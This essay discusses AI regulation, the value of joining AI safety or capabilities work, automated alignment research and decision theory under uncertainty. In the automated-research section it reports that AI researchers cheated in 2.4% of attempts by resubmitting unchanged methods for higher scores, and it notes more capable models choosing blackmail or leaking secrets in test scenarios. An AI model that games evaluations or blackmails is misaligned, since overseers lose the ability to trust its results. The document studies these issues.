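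### Promising both a limit on risk and a deadline

A government that slowed a laboratory would probably want to limit the danger each month without letting a foreign rival overtake the laboratory. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline that lets no new level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. Either promise is easy to keep alone, because a laboratory can meet the deadline by ignoring the danger or stay under the ceiling by never building a dangerous model.

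In Gan's example, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.049 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe each month from three companies together. The hazard must therefore fall by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

Even with all its computing power in safety research, the laboratory needs 2.9 months for each halving:

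$$5.8\times 2.9\approx 17\text{ months}$$

The deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than development takes at full speed. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan estimates, each halving takes 5.9 months and the total is about 34 months, which exceeds the deadline. Keeping both promises is impossible if productivity is below 57% of Gan's estimate.

If *a* is the productivity as a fraction of that estimate, the time needed is about 17/*a* months, which grows without limit as *a* approaches zero. For any deadline the regulator chooses, some productivity is too low to meet it, so nobody can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline without first ruling out very low productivity. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work doesn't help, because the laboratory still has to produce the same amount of safety knowledge.

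The 57% figure is also optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the new models. Gan therefore designed a plan that includes development. For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. With this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. Gan doesn't know whether any plan works if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

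The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years. If better evidence about safety research let the regulator rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, the laboratory could keep the same promises while spending 7.5 months on safety alone instead of 12, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

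A monthly ceiling is weaker protection than it may seem. A laboratory that stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than if it had gone at full speed.

Fixing each activity's share of computing power makes development dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. In one version of the minimum shares, capability research gets 7.7% of computing power and development takes 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer running each dangerous model. Unless the regulator has some evidence that safety research works, it therefore can't tell whether slowing down would raise or lower the risk.

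### When extra time is most useful

Amodei's view that stronger models make safety research more productive could be a reason to pause later. Gan tested this with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. If the productivity of safety research never changes, pausing at the start is best and lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end.

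Waiting to pause helps only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works on the strongest models, the best time to pause is after about nine months. The risk then falls to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. In the example, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. With the usual 5% of computing power in safety research, pausing for an extra month does more harm than good after about month 16, because the laboratory is already running a dangerous model and little of the danger is still ahead. The example starts only when AI can do all software engineering, so it can't test Amodei's claim that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

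### Rivals and adjustable limits

Gan's models have one laboratory that follows the rules, and the 12-month deadline represents its rivals. Two other 2026 papers that Gan cites model the rivalry directly. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race in which each company chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model competitors who set their pace as the race goes on, with a fixed threshold for safety. Such models are better suited to predicting what companies will do, while Gan's show what a regulator could achieve if companies obeyed.

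The difference matters because a company that develops AI recklessly endangers people who have no say in its budget. Jones concludes that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that after Amodei called for regulation, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would develop AI at a safe pace on their own, and President Trump rejected new rules. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't require them to devote any computing power to safety research.

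A regulator could also change the rules as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a speed limit that adapts to what a company learns by building a technology and by waiting. As Gan describes their result, such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how people will learn about the dangers. In Gan's model, the regulator knows the dangers but not how well research reduces them. An adjustable limit would let the regulator respond if safety research proved disappointing. It couldn't preserve both promises, though, because producing enough safety knowledge takes the same time under any rule.

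## What one more person changes, and whether safety work speeds up capabilities

Someone choosing a career can add one worker to a field, but can't decide how a laboratory divides its computing power. How much that worker adds depends on how many people already work in the field and on side effects, since some safety research makes AI more capable.

### How many people do each kind of work

According to a September 2025 count, about 620 people worked full-time on technical safety research at 68 active organisations, and about 490 worked full-time on policy, forecasting and advocacy at 45 organisations. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly 750 by autumn 2026.

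The person who made the count used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at one Californian group objected that the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the count left out Chinese institutes and academics who don't call their work safety. An employee of a British research centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre belonged in the count.

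Estimates of all the safety work ever done are even rougher. A 2026 forum post, *how hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer*, gives a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, including part-time work. Its author got most of the figures from Claude and ChatGPT, whose answers differed for reasons he couldn't find.

Capabilities workers are harder to count because many work at companies that publish little. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert views on jobs that advance AI, one contributor based their count on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The latest AI Impacts survey went to almost 20,000 published researchers. That list includes some safety researchers and leaves out engineers who don't publish, but as a rough guide it suggests about 30 AI researchers for every technical safety researcher.

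### What the next person adds

The career estimates discussed earlier assume that each doubling of effort reduces risk by the same amount. If that amount is one percentage point, a field of 1,000 people needs 1,000 more to achieve it, while a field of 10,000 needs 10,000 more. One more person lowers the risk by about 14 in a million in the smaller field and 1.4 in a million in the larger one.

A common mistake is to estimate what one more person adds by dividing a field's total achievement by the number of people in it. A comment on *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety* points out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. In the example, the first 1,000 people lower the risk by ten percentage points in total, and the first 500 account for nine of those points. The average person therefore lowers the risk by 100 in a million,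 seven times as much as the next person would.

These figures assume that the newcomer adds one person to the field. Many safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a successful applicant may take the place of someone almost as good. But many of these programmes leave places empty, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standard. Someone who meets it may therefore displace nobody, while someone just below it may add more in a different role, such as running the programmes.

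### When AI does the research

AI can also enlarge a field. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, obeying harmful requests and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong.

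Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks (standard tests). Then they shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from them entirely. A method failed if it significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

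The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five automated researchers for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200. The comparison was unfair to the people, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates its quality. But Chen and colleagues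 also gave 30 new automated researchers human ideas as starting points, and those researchers did no better than 30 that chose their own.

In another experiment, an automated researcher built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the researcher raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The score covers only the ten faults.

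These results could mean that an additional human safety researcher is now less valuable. If AI does as much research as 9,000 people, a newcomer to a field of 1,000 humans is joining the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and adds a tenth as much proportionally. The results could also make early work on directing the automation more valuable, since someone who makes that AI research 1% more productive adds as much as 90 people.

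Which is true depends on the job. The study suggests that people who devise training methods for measurable faults will soon have cheap competition from automated researchers. But people chose the faults and checked the benchmarks, which mattered because when the automated researchers worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The automated researchers also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, but warn that an AI that pursued high scores more strongly might manipulate the tests themselves.

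Nobody can automate research in this way on a danger that has no benchmark. The study cites Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people struggle to judge the answers, because errors pass unnoticed. A newcomer who builds tests for such dangers, or ways to check automated research, therefore has a better chance of making a lasting difference. That work is most useful before companies hand over much of their safety research to AI. It may also help safety research keep up with capabilities research, which Chen and colleagues expect automation to speed up more because its results are easier to measure.

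### Safety research that makes AI more capable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term *capabilities externalities* for gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. For example, teaching a model to be truthful may involve teaching it more facts, which makes it more capable. Teaching it to admit when it is unsure increases its capabilities less directly.

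One proposal is for researchers to measure how much a method improves both safety and general abilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A method passes if it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. Suppose a method raises a safety score by ten points and a capability score by five. If models that gain five capability points usually gain eight safety points anyway, only two of the ten safety points are extra. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capabilities almost unchanged.

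Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that others will build them anyway.

The best-known dispute is about *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer cleverer answers, so the method can make models more intelligent in general. They would rather train models on lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours defends aligning language models. The expert agrees that it makes them more useful, but says it does little to improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which the expert considers a key source of the danger. Both arguments can be right,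 because a method that teaches a model nothing new can still speed up progress if it makes the product popular and attracts investment. Neither step of the proposed test would detect that effect.

Speeding up advanced AI even slightly can cancel out a safety researcher's contribution. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, each hour of research time lost because AI arrives sooner raises the risk by about 1.1 in a million. A researcher whose safety work lowers the risk by 14 in a million therefore increases it overall if the same work brings advanced AI forward by more than about 13 hours.

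### Does capability bring safety with it?

If more capable models are automatically safer, a company can present ordinary progress as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by comparing 26 chat models' overall capability scores, based on 12 benchmarks, with their results on safety benchmarks. Capability had a correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, where 100% means that two tests rank the models identically. Both are common measures of how well a model's answers match human preferences. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so these supposed measures of alignment behaved much like additional capability benchmarks.

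More recent studies that measure harmful behaviour mostly find a weaker link with general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 10% between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's real circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a finding that honesty doesn't rise with general capability.

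Larger models aren't reliably safer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), larger Gemma models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen and Llama models did worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly concludes that some safety properties improve with scale, some worsen, and many change little or show no clear pattern.

Small samples and badly chosen scores can mislead in either direction. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was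 −44%, but it shrank to −16% when they tested 40 models.

The newer results suggest that ordinary progress alone won't solve many safety problems, which leaves room for work aimed at safety. But they show only whether improving capabilities improves safety, not whether safety research also improves capabilities. To learn that, researchers would have to compare a model's capabilities before and after applying a safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. Chen and colleagues made half of that comparison, since they rejected methods that significantly reduced capabilities but had no rule against methods that increased them.

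### When capabilities work might reduce risk

Some people think capabilities work can make AI safer. The forum post *when capabilities work is the safe bet* supposes that large language models are easier to align than other routes to superintelligence. If so, making them more capable would increase the chance that the first superintelligence is of the safer kind.

Let *L* be the probability that the first superintelligence is based on a language model, and let *d*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>N</sub> be the probabilities of catastrophe if it is and if it isn't. The total risk is:

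$$P=L\,d_L+(1-L)\,d_N$$

In the post's example, a genius can raise or lower any one of these probabilities by 10% of its current value. Safety work on language models lowers the total risk by one percentage point, capabilities work on them lowers it by almost four, and making the other kinds of AI safer lowers it by almost five. The table's starting values of *L* = 50%, *d*<sub>L</sub> = 20% and *d*<sub>N</sub> = 95% reproduce these results.

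| Work | What changes | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.5% | None |
| Safety of language models | *d*<sub>L</sub> falls to 18% | 56.5% | 1.0 point |
| Capabilities of language models | *L* rises to 55% | 53.75% | 3.75 points |
| Safety of other kinds of AI | *d*<sub>N</sub> falls to 85.5% | 52.75% | 4.75 points |

The author warns that these numbers shouldn't be taken seriously and that the 10% is arbitrary. Many people are already trying to build superintelligence from language models, so one more person may hardly change *L*. Making other kinds of AI safe might also be so hard that the effort is wasted.

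The calculation also leaves out timing. If the extra capabilities work made language models arrive sooner, and the lost preparation raised *d*<sub>L</sub> from 20% to about 27%, the benefit would disappear. So the argument is strongest for someone who is confident that language models are much safer, thinks another kind of AI might well overtake them, and can affect which kind comes first more than how soon it arrives. Even in the post's example, safety work on the other kinds of AI does more good.

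### Taking a job at a frontier laboratory

The companies that build the most capable models employ both safety researchers and people who make those models stronger. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and published 11 anonymous replies. The respondents wrote when these companies were much smaller, before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but their main arguments still apply.

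The contributor who counted 6,000 conference authors argued that one more researcher would increase capabilities work by only 1/6,000, and that people worried about AI could do more good by influencing their colleagues and learning skills that safety research might later need. But a small share of a large effort can still matter. If a year's work by one of 6,000 equally productive researchers brought advanced AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, that would be about an hour and a half. Using the earlier figures for people alive now, this would mean about 16,000 lives lost in expectation if the risk were 20%, or a few thousand saved if it were 5%. Anyone considering capabilities work would have to weigh this effect against the benefits of influence and learning.

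Another contributor thought the lost time was the main objection. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence, or 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years after it arrives. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they need ten years before it arrives to solve the other half. Capabilities work that shortens those ten years does harm even if stronger models make some safety research easier.

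The kind of work also matters. One reply advised particular care with making large models cheaper to train, because once such work becomes public, it removes an obstacle for everyone. Several contributors were less worried about junior staff, who learn a lot and contribute little at first. Another thought capabilities work at a large laboratory could be worthwhile if the employee helped rival companies trust one another enough to agree on safety rules.

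Employees may also change their minds for bad reasons. One contributor had noticed that people at these companies tend to decide that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed wishful thinking and the desire to fit in. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since described seeing such pressures himself. These pressures don't affect everyone equally, as the worried current and former employees interviewed in 2026 show. One safety researcher at Anthropic thinks that current models are quite well aligned and present efforts are working, but that the problem will probably become much harder.

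A more recent online debate was about whether to take a job doing only safety work at an AI laboratory. A critic advised software engineers never to take such jobs, because the company would use any findings that improved its products and could keep the rest secret. A defender replied that raising a laboratory's chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. If success meant survival for everyone alive now, that increase would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Outside researchers also need someone at the company who can apply their methods.

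The critic is right that good intentions don't determine what the company does with the work, but they don't determine how published research is used either, since any laboratory can use it. An applicant can at least ask whether the safety team chooses its own projects, whether it can publish its findings, and whether it has ever delayed a release. If the answers are poor, the applicant could instead test models for an independent organisation. One of the experts advised employees not to become so dependent on the job, financially or psychologically, that they could not leave.

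## Choosing when no probability can be defended

The value of a safety job or a medical project depends partly on how the future turns out, and published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. Someone who can't defend any one estimate still has to choose. The choice then depends on their decision rule as well as the evidence, and the same person might choose different work under different rules.

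### An invented example

Suppose the future will be one of three worlds. In world A, the risk from AI is high and work can reduce it. In world B, AI is safe by default, so the main harm comes from delay. In world C, humans keep control of AI but power becomes concentrated in a small group. The table gives invented payoffs for putting a fixed amount of effort into each option, where 0 means the effort makes no difference.

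| Option | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Capabilities work | −8 | 4 | −3 |
| Beneficial technology | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Work outside AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Safety work does a lot of good in A and none in B, where there is no danger to reduce. In C it does some harm, because more obedient AI is useful to the ruling group. Capabilities work leaves less time for safety research in A, brings benefits sooner in B and strengthens the ruling group in C. Beneficial technology, which here includes protective tools, helps in A and B, but the ruling group can misuse some of it in C. Work outside AI, such as distributing mosquito nets, does the same modest good in every case.

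With credences of 20% in A, 60% in B and 20% in C, safety work has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.6. The next table shows the same calculation for every option and three other sets of credences.

| Credences in A, B and C | Safety | Capabilities | Beneficial technology | Outside AI | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1 | Beneficial technology |
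| 40%, 40%, 20% | 3.6 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | Safety |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.4 | 3.05 | 2.8 | 1 | Capabilities |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | −1.1 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 1 | Outside AI |

So any of the four can have the highest expected value. If the credence in C stays at 20% and the credence in A is *a*, safety work is worth 10*a* − 0.4 and beneficial technology is worth 2.2 whatever *a* is. Safety work is better when *a* is above 26%. Capabilities work is best only when *a* is below about 3%.

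The main objection to using expected value here is that it gives a firm answer based on numbers nobody can defend. Under this method, someone who puts A at 20% and someone who puts it at 30% should do different work, even though neither can show that the other is wrong. Small errors near the threshold matter little, since at 25% the two options differ by only 0.1 in expected value. But someone who chose beneficial technology because they put A at 20%, when the evidence supported 40%, would lose 1.4.

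### Rules that ignore probabilities

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −2 for safety, −8 for capabilities, −1 for beneficial technology and 1 for work outside AI, so maximin favours work outside AI. The objection is that only the worst case counts. Work outside AI would still rank first even if safety work were worth 10,000 in world A, or if world C had a one-in-a-million chance.

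*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret across the possible worlds is smallest. An option's *regret* in a world is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff in that world. In world B, for example, the best payoff is 4 and safety work has a payoff of 0, so its regret is 4.

| Option | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
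| Safety work | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Capabilities work | 18 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Beneficial technology | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Work outside AI | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Minimax regret therefore favours safety work. Gan used the same rule in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to divide a laboratory's computing power.

The usual objection is that the answer can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a campaign against concentrated power, with payoffs of −1, 0 and 7. The best payoff in world C rises from 1 to 7, which raises safety work's largest regret to 9 and beneficial technology's to 8. The campaign's largest regret is 11, so it isn't the choice, but adding it changes the choice from safety work to beneficial technology. A defender can reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so new opportunities ought to matter. Even so, someone who used this rule to pick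 a career would have to worry that leaving a job off the list had changed the answer.

### Acting on a range of credences

Most people know too little to give exact probabilities, but they know enough that they shouldn't ignore probability completely. Imprecise credences represent this partial knowledge as all the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence, rather than a single set. Philosophers call each of these sets *admissible*.

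A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows that people naturally treat known odds differently from unknown ones. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single probability of drawing black fits both preferences, but in each case they choose the bet whose odds they know.

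In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers how someone with imprecise credences should act. Under the *maximality rule*, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every admissible set of credences. If all four sets in the earlier table are admissible, the rule permits every option, because each is best on one of them.

The main objection to maximality is that it can permit almost anything. But it does give guidance when the range of probabilities is narrower. Suppose the credence in C is 20% and the credence in A could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Beneficial technology is worth 2.2 throughout, while work outside AI is worth 1 and capabilities work at most 1.4, so maximality excludes both and leaves safety work and beneficial technology. If the range for A were 30% to 60%, only safety work would remain. To settle on safety work, the person needs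 only good reason to think that the probability of A is above 26%, rather than an exact figure.

A rule stricter than maximality permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible set of probabilities. Suppose only the second and third rows of the table are admissible. Safety is best on one and capabilities on the other, so the stricter rule forbids beneficial technology. Maximality permits it, because neither alternative beats it on both rows. This seems to favour maximality, since beneficial technology is a sensible compromise that does fairly well on both. If every set of probabilities between the two rows is also admissible, beneficial technology is best on some of them, so both rules permit it.

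Both rules can lead someone to pass up a guaranteed profit over a series of choices, as Mogensen explains with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A person is first offered a bet that pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. They are then offered a second bet that pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first is worth taking on its own only if the claim is less than 60% likely, and the second only if it is more than 40% likely. Someone whose credence ranges from 20% to 80% may therefore refuse each in turn and miss the $5.

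A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. When A is between 10% and 40% and C is 20%, the lowest values are 0.6 for safety, −2.2 for capabilities, 2.2 for beneficial technology and 1 for work outside AI. The rule therefore favours beneficial technology, whereas maximin, applied directly to the worlds, favoured leaving AI. Someone who follows this rule and plans ahead also takes both of Elga's bets. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also cites a proof by Bradley and Steele that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information.

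### Consequences nobody can trace

In the invented example, anyone who knew which world was coming would know what to do. But real actions have consequences that continue for centuries, and nobody can trace them all. As a result, we can't tell which action is better, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates a harmless form of the problem from a serious one. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay can change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the woman. These effects don't fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the total, whether good or bad, is on average about 80 times the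 size of one effect.

These distant effects cancel in expectation. Nobody has any reason to think that helping the woman is more likely than ignoring her to produce a future tyrant, so it makes sense to give both possibilities equal credence. The philosopher James Lenman objects that treating possibilities equally in the absence of evidence leads to contradictions. A person who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give red a 50% chance, because the book is either red or not red, or a 10% chance, because there are ten possible colours. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an online guide to the debate, agrees with Greaves. It argues that even if the general principle has problems, expecting a stranger's rescue to be likelier to cause distant genocides than to prevent them would be unwarranted.

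The serious form, *complex cluelessness*, arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. Mogensen's example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a life is better than granting a wish if nothing else differs. But saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might produce more inventions or more environmental damage. Either could slightly change the risk of extinction, and if the future may contain a vast number of people, even an immeasurably small change could matter more than the child's life.

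Mogensen concludes that, under maximality, someone who cares only about the total good may give to either charity. He doesn't claim maximality is correct, and he is inclined to believe the usual recommendations are right. But he knows of no decision theory that supports them and gives due weight to both the distant future and people's ignorance of it.

AI safety work faces the same problem. It may reduce the chance of catastrophe, but it may also speed up the arrival of powerful AI or make that AI more useful to a dictator. Mogensen adds that nobody can observe whether an attempt to improve the distant future has worked, so people have to rely on intuition, which has a poor record where researchers can test it.

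### Considerations nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen describe effects that people can at least name. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that many important consequences have not occurred to anyone, which he calls *unawareness*. Even the outcomes people have in mind are often too vague to value precisely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, could describe many different futures.

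DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a forum post that happens to share its title with Greaves's paper, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action for the good of everyone, people need a reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
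3. Their understanding is in fact that coarse for every pair of actions.

The best support for the third step is how often new considerations have reversed earlier advice, such as Bostrom's 2002 recommendation to promote superintelligence. Critics reply that unknown considerations are as likely to favour an action as to count against it, so people can treat them as cancelling out, as in the case of the old woman. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, and that there is no reason for this evidence to balance exactly.

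His answer shows that an exact balance is hard to justify, but the third step has to hold for every possible comparison, including a choice between running a test for dangerous AI behaviour and secretly falsifying its results. Most people would think they had good reason to prefer the first, even after admitting how much they don't know.

DiGiovanni also limits his conclusion to efforts to do the most good across all of time and space. It leaves people free to act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. Someone who accepted his argument could still have reason to care for a sick parent or to refuse a job that required lying to the public.

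### Setting aside effects of unknown sign

A more practical response is to ignore the effects whose direction nobody can determine and base the decision on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea using Mogensen's two charities. In the example, a mosquito net is worth 10 to one child and a granted wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth 50 if humanity keeps enough natural resources and −100 if it runs out.

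Suppose the chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for the net. The wish then has a total expected value of 6, and the net has one anywhere from −60 to 15, so nobody can say which is higher. If we set aside the effect on the future, only the benefits to the two children remain, and the net is better by 10 to 1.

In the simplest version of the method, we ignore each person for whom the better option is unclear. Kollin and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. For example, suppose option 1 gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Cara, but nobody has any idea which. Option 2 gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara option 1 would leave out. Option 2 is certain to produce more benefit in total, 20 units rather than 11. But the better option is unclear for Ben and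 for Cara, so we would ignore them both and choose option 1 because it is better for Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to use the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is everyone, and option 2 wins. Both versions can still rank three options in a circle, with each better than one of the others and worse than the other. A person might then make a series of trades and end up worse off than they started. Kollin and colleagues revise the method for sequences of choices to prevent this, but they are not confident that they have found the best revision, especially when people can gather information along the way.

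The method usually favours causes with near-term benefits, because long-run effects are generally harder to predict. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that imprecision doesn't seriously weaken the case for improving the distant future. They think no reasonable set of credences includes one on which spending $100,000 on work against AI risk saves only one life. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident. Even if everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, attempts to prevent it can backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

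Setting aside the distant future would not necessarily rule out AI safety work. If a catastrophe could happen within ten years, most of its first victims are alive today, so the effect on them is not remote. The choice then depends on whether a particular project clearly makes those people safer. The case is fairly good for a test that helps companies catch dangerous models before release. It is weaker for research that might either improve alignment or speed up capabilities, and someone using this method might have to ignore that research's effect on the risk altogether.

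### Whether a best guess is better than none

All these responses assume that people may refuse to settle on a single probability. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that a range can be criticized as arbitrary just as an exact figure can. Someone who won't put A at 26%, because nothing in the evidence singles out that number, still has to explain why their range ends at 40% and not 41%. Carr thinks people should instead be uncertain about what to believe, which amounts to a form of precise credence.

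Another approach is to keep the range of probabilities but settle on one when acting. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* develops the philosopher Sarah Moss's suggestion that people with imprecise credences must identify with a precise one when they make a decision. In Elga's example, a person who adopted any single credence and kept to it would never refuse both bets, and one who adopted 50% would take both and make $5. *Should you go with your best guess* argues instead that indeterminate beliefs can be rational and are a workable alternative to a best guess.

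In the comments on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, a reader made a simpler case for carrying on as before. The action that seemed best is still best if the argument for cluelessness fails, and no other action is better if it succeeds. Another reader replied that a successful argument would remove the original reasons for the choice. The first reader is right that cluelessness alone gives nobody a reason to switch, but that is a weak defence of a demanding career. If the argument succeeds, someone who finds safety work miserable and would rather teach has no reason to stay for the sake of the total good.

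The best-guess reply is stronger if people's judgment is at least slightly better than chance. Suppose choosing the better of two actions gains 100 units and choosing the worse one loses 100. A person who is right 51% of the time gains 2 units on average. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of such accuracy when the outcome is the total effect on the future. The ideas that occur to people may be a biased sample, so their judgment could even be worse than chance. If its accuracy might be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the expected gain from following it is anywhere from −10 to 10 units, which is again imprecise.

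So the reply depends on whether people can rule out that their guesses are worse than chance. They often can for effects within the next few years, because they can compare past guesses with results and correct mistakes. For example, a safety researcher can find out whether a laboratory adopted a method and whether it caught failures. Nobody can make that comparison for effects over thousands of years, and a best guess about them may be no more than a way to pick an option and act.

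### When to split effort

Splitting effort between options can protect a group from being badly wrong. In the invented example, assume that half the effort produces half the payoff. If a society puts 60% of its effort into safety and 40% into beneficial technology, its largest regret is:

$$0.6\times 0+0.4\times 7=0.6\times 4+0.4\times 1=2.8$$

The first sum is the regret in world A, and the second is the regret in world B. The regret in world C is 2.6. The largest regret from safety work alone was 4, and no other mixture of the four options has a largest regret below 2.8.

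The other rules are less favourable to splitting. Under maximin, the society should still put everything into work outside AI, because any effort elsewhere lowers its payoff in world C. Under expected value, splitting lowers the expected payoff whenever payoffs grow in proportion to effort. At the first set of credences, beneficial technology alone has an expected payoff of 2.2, compared with about 1.8 for the 60:40 split.

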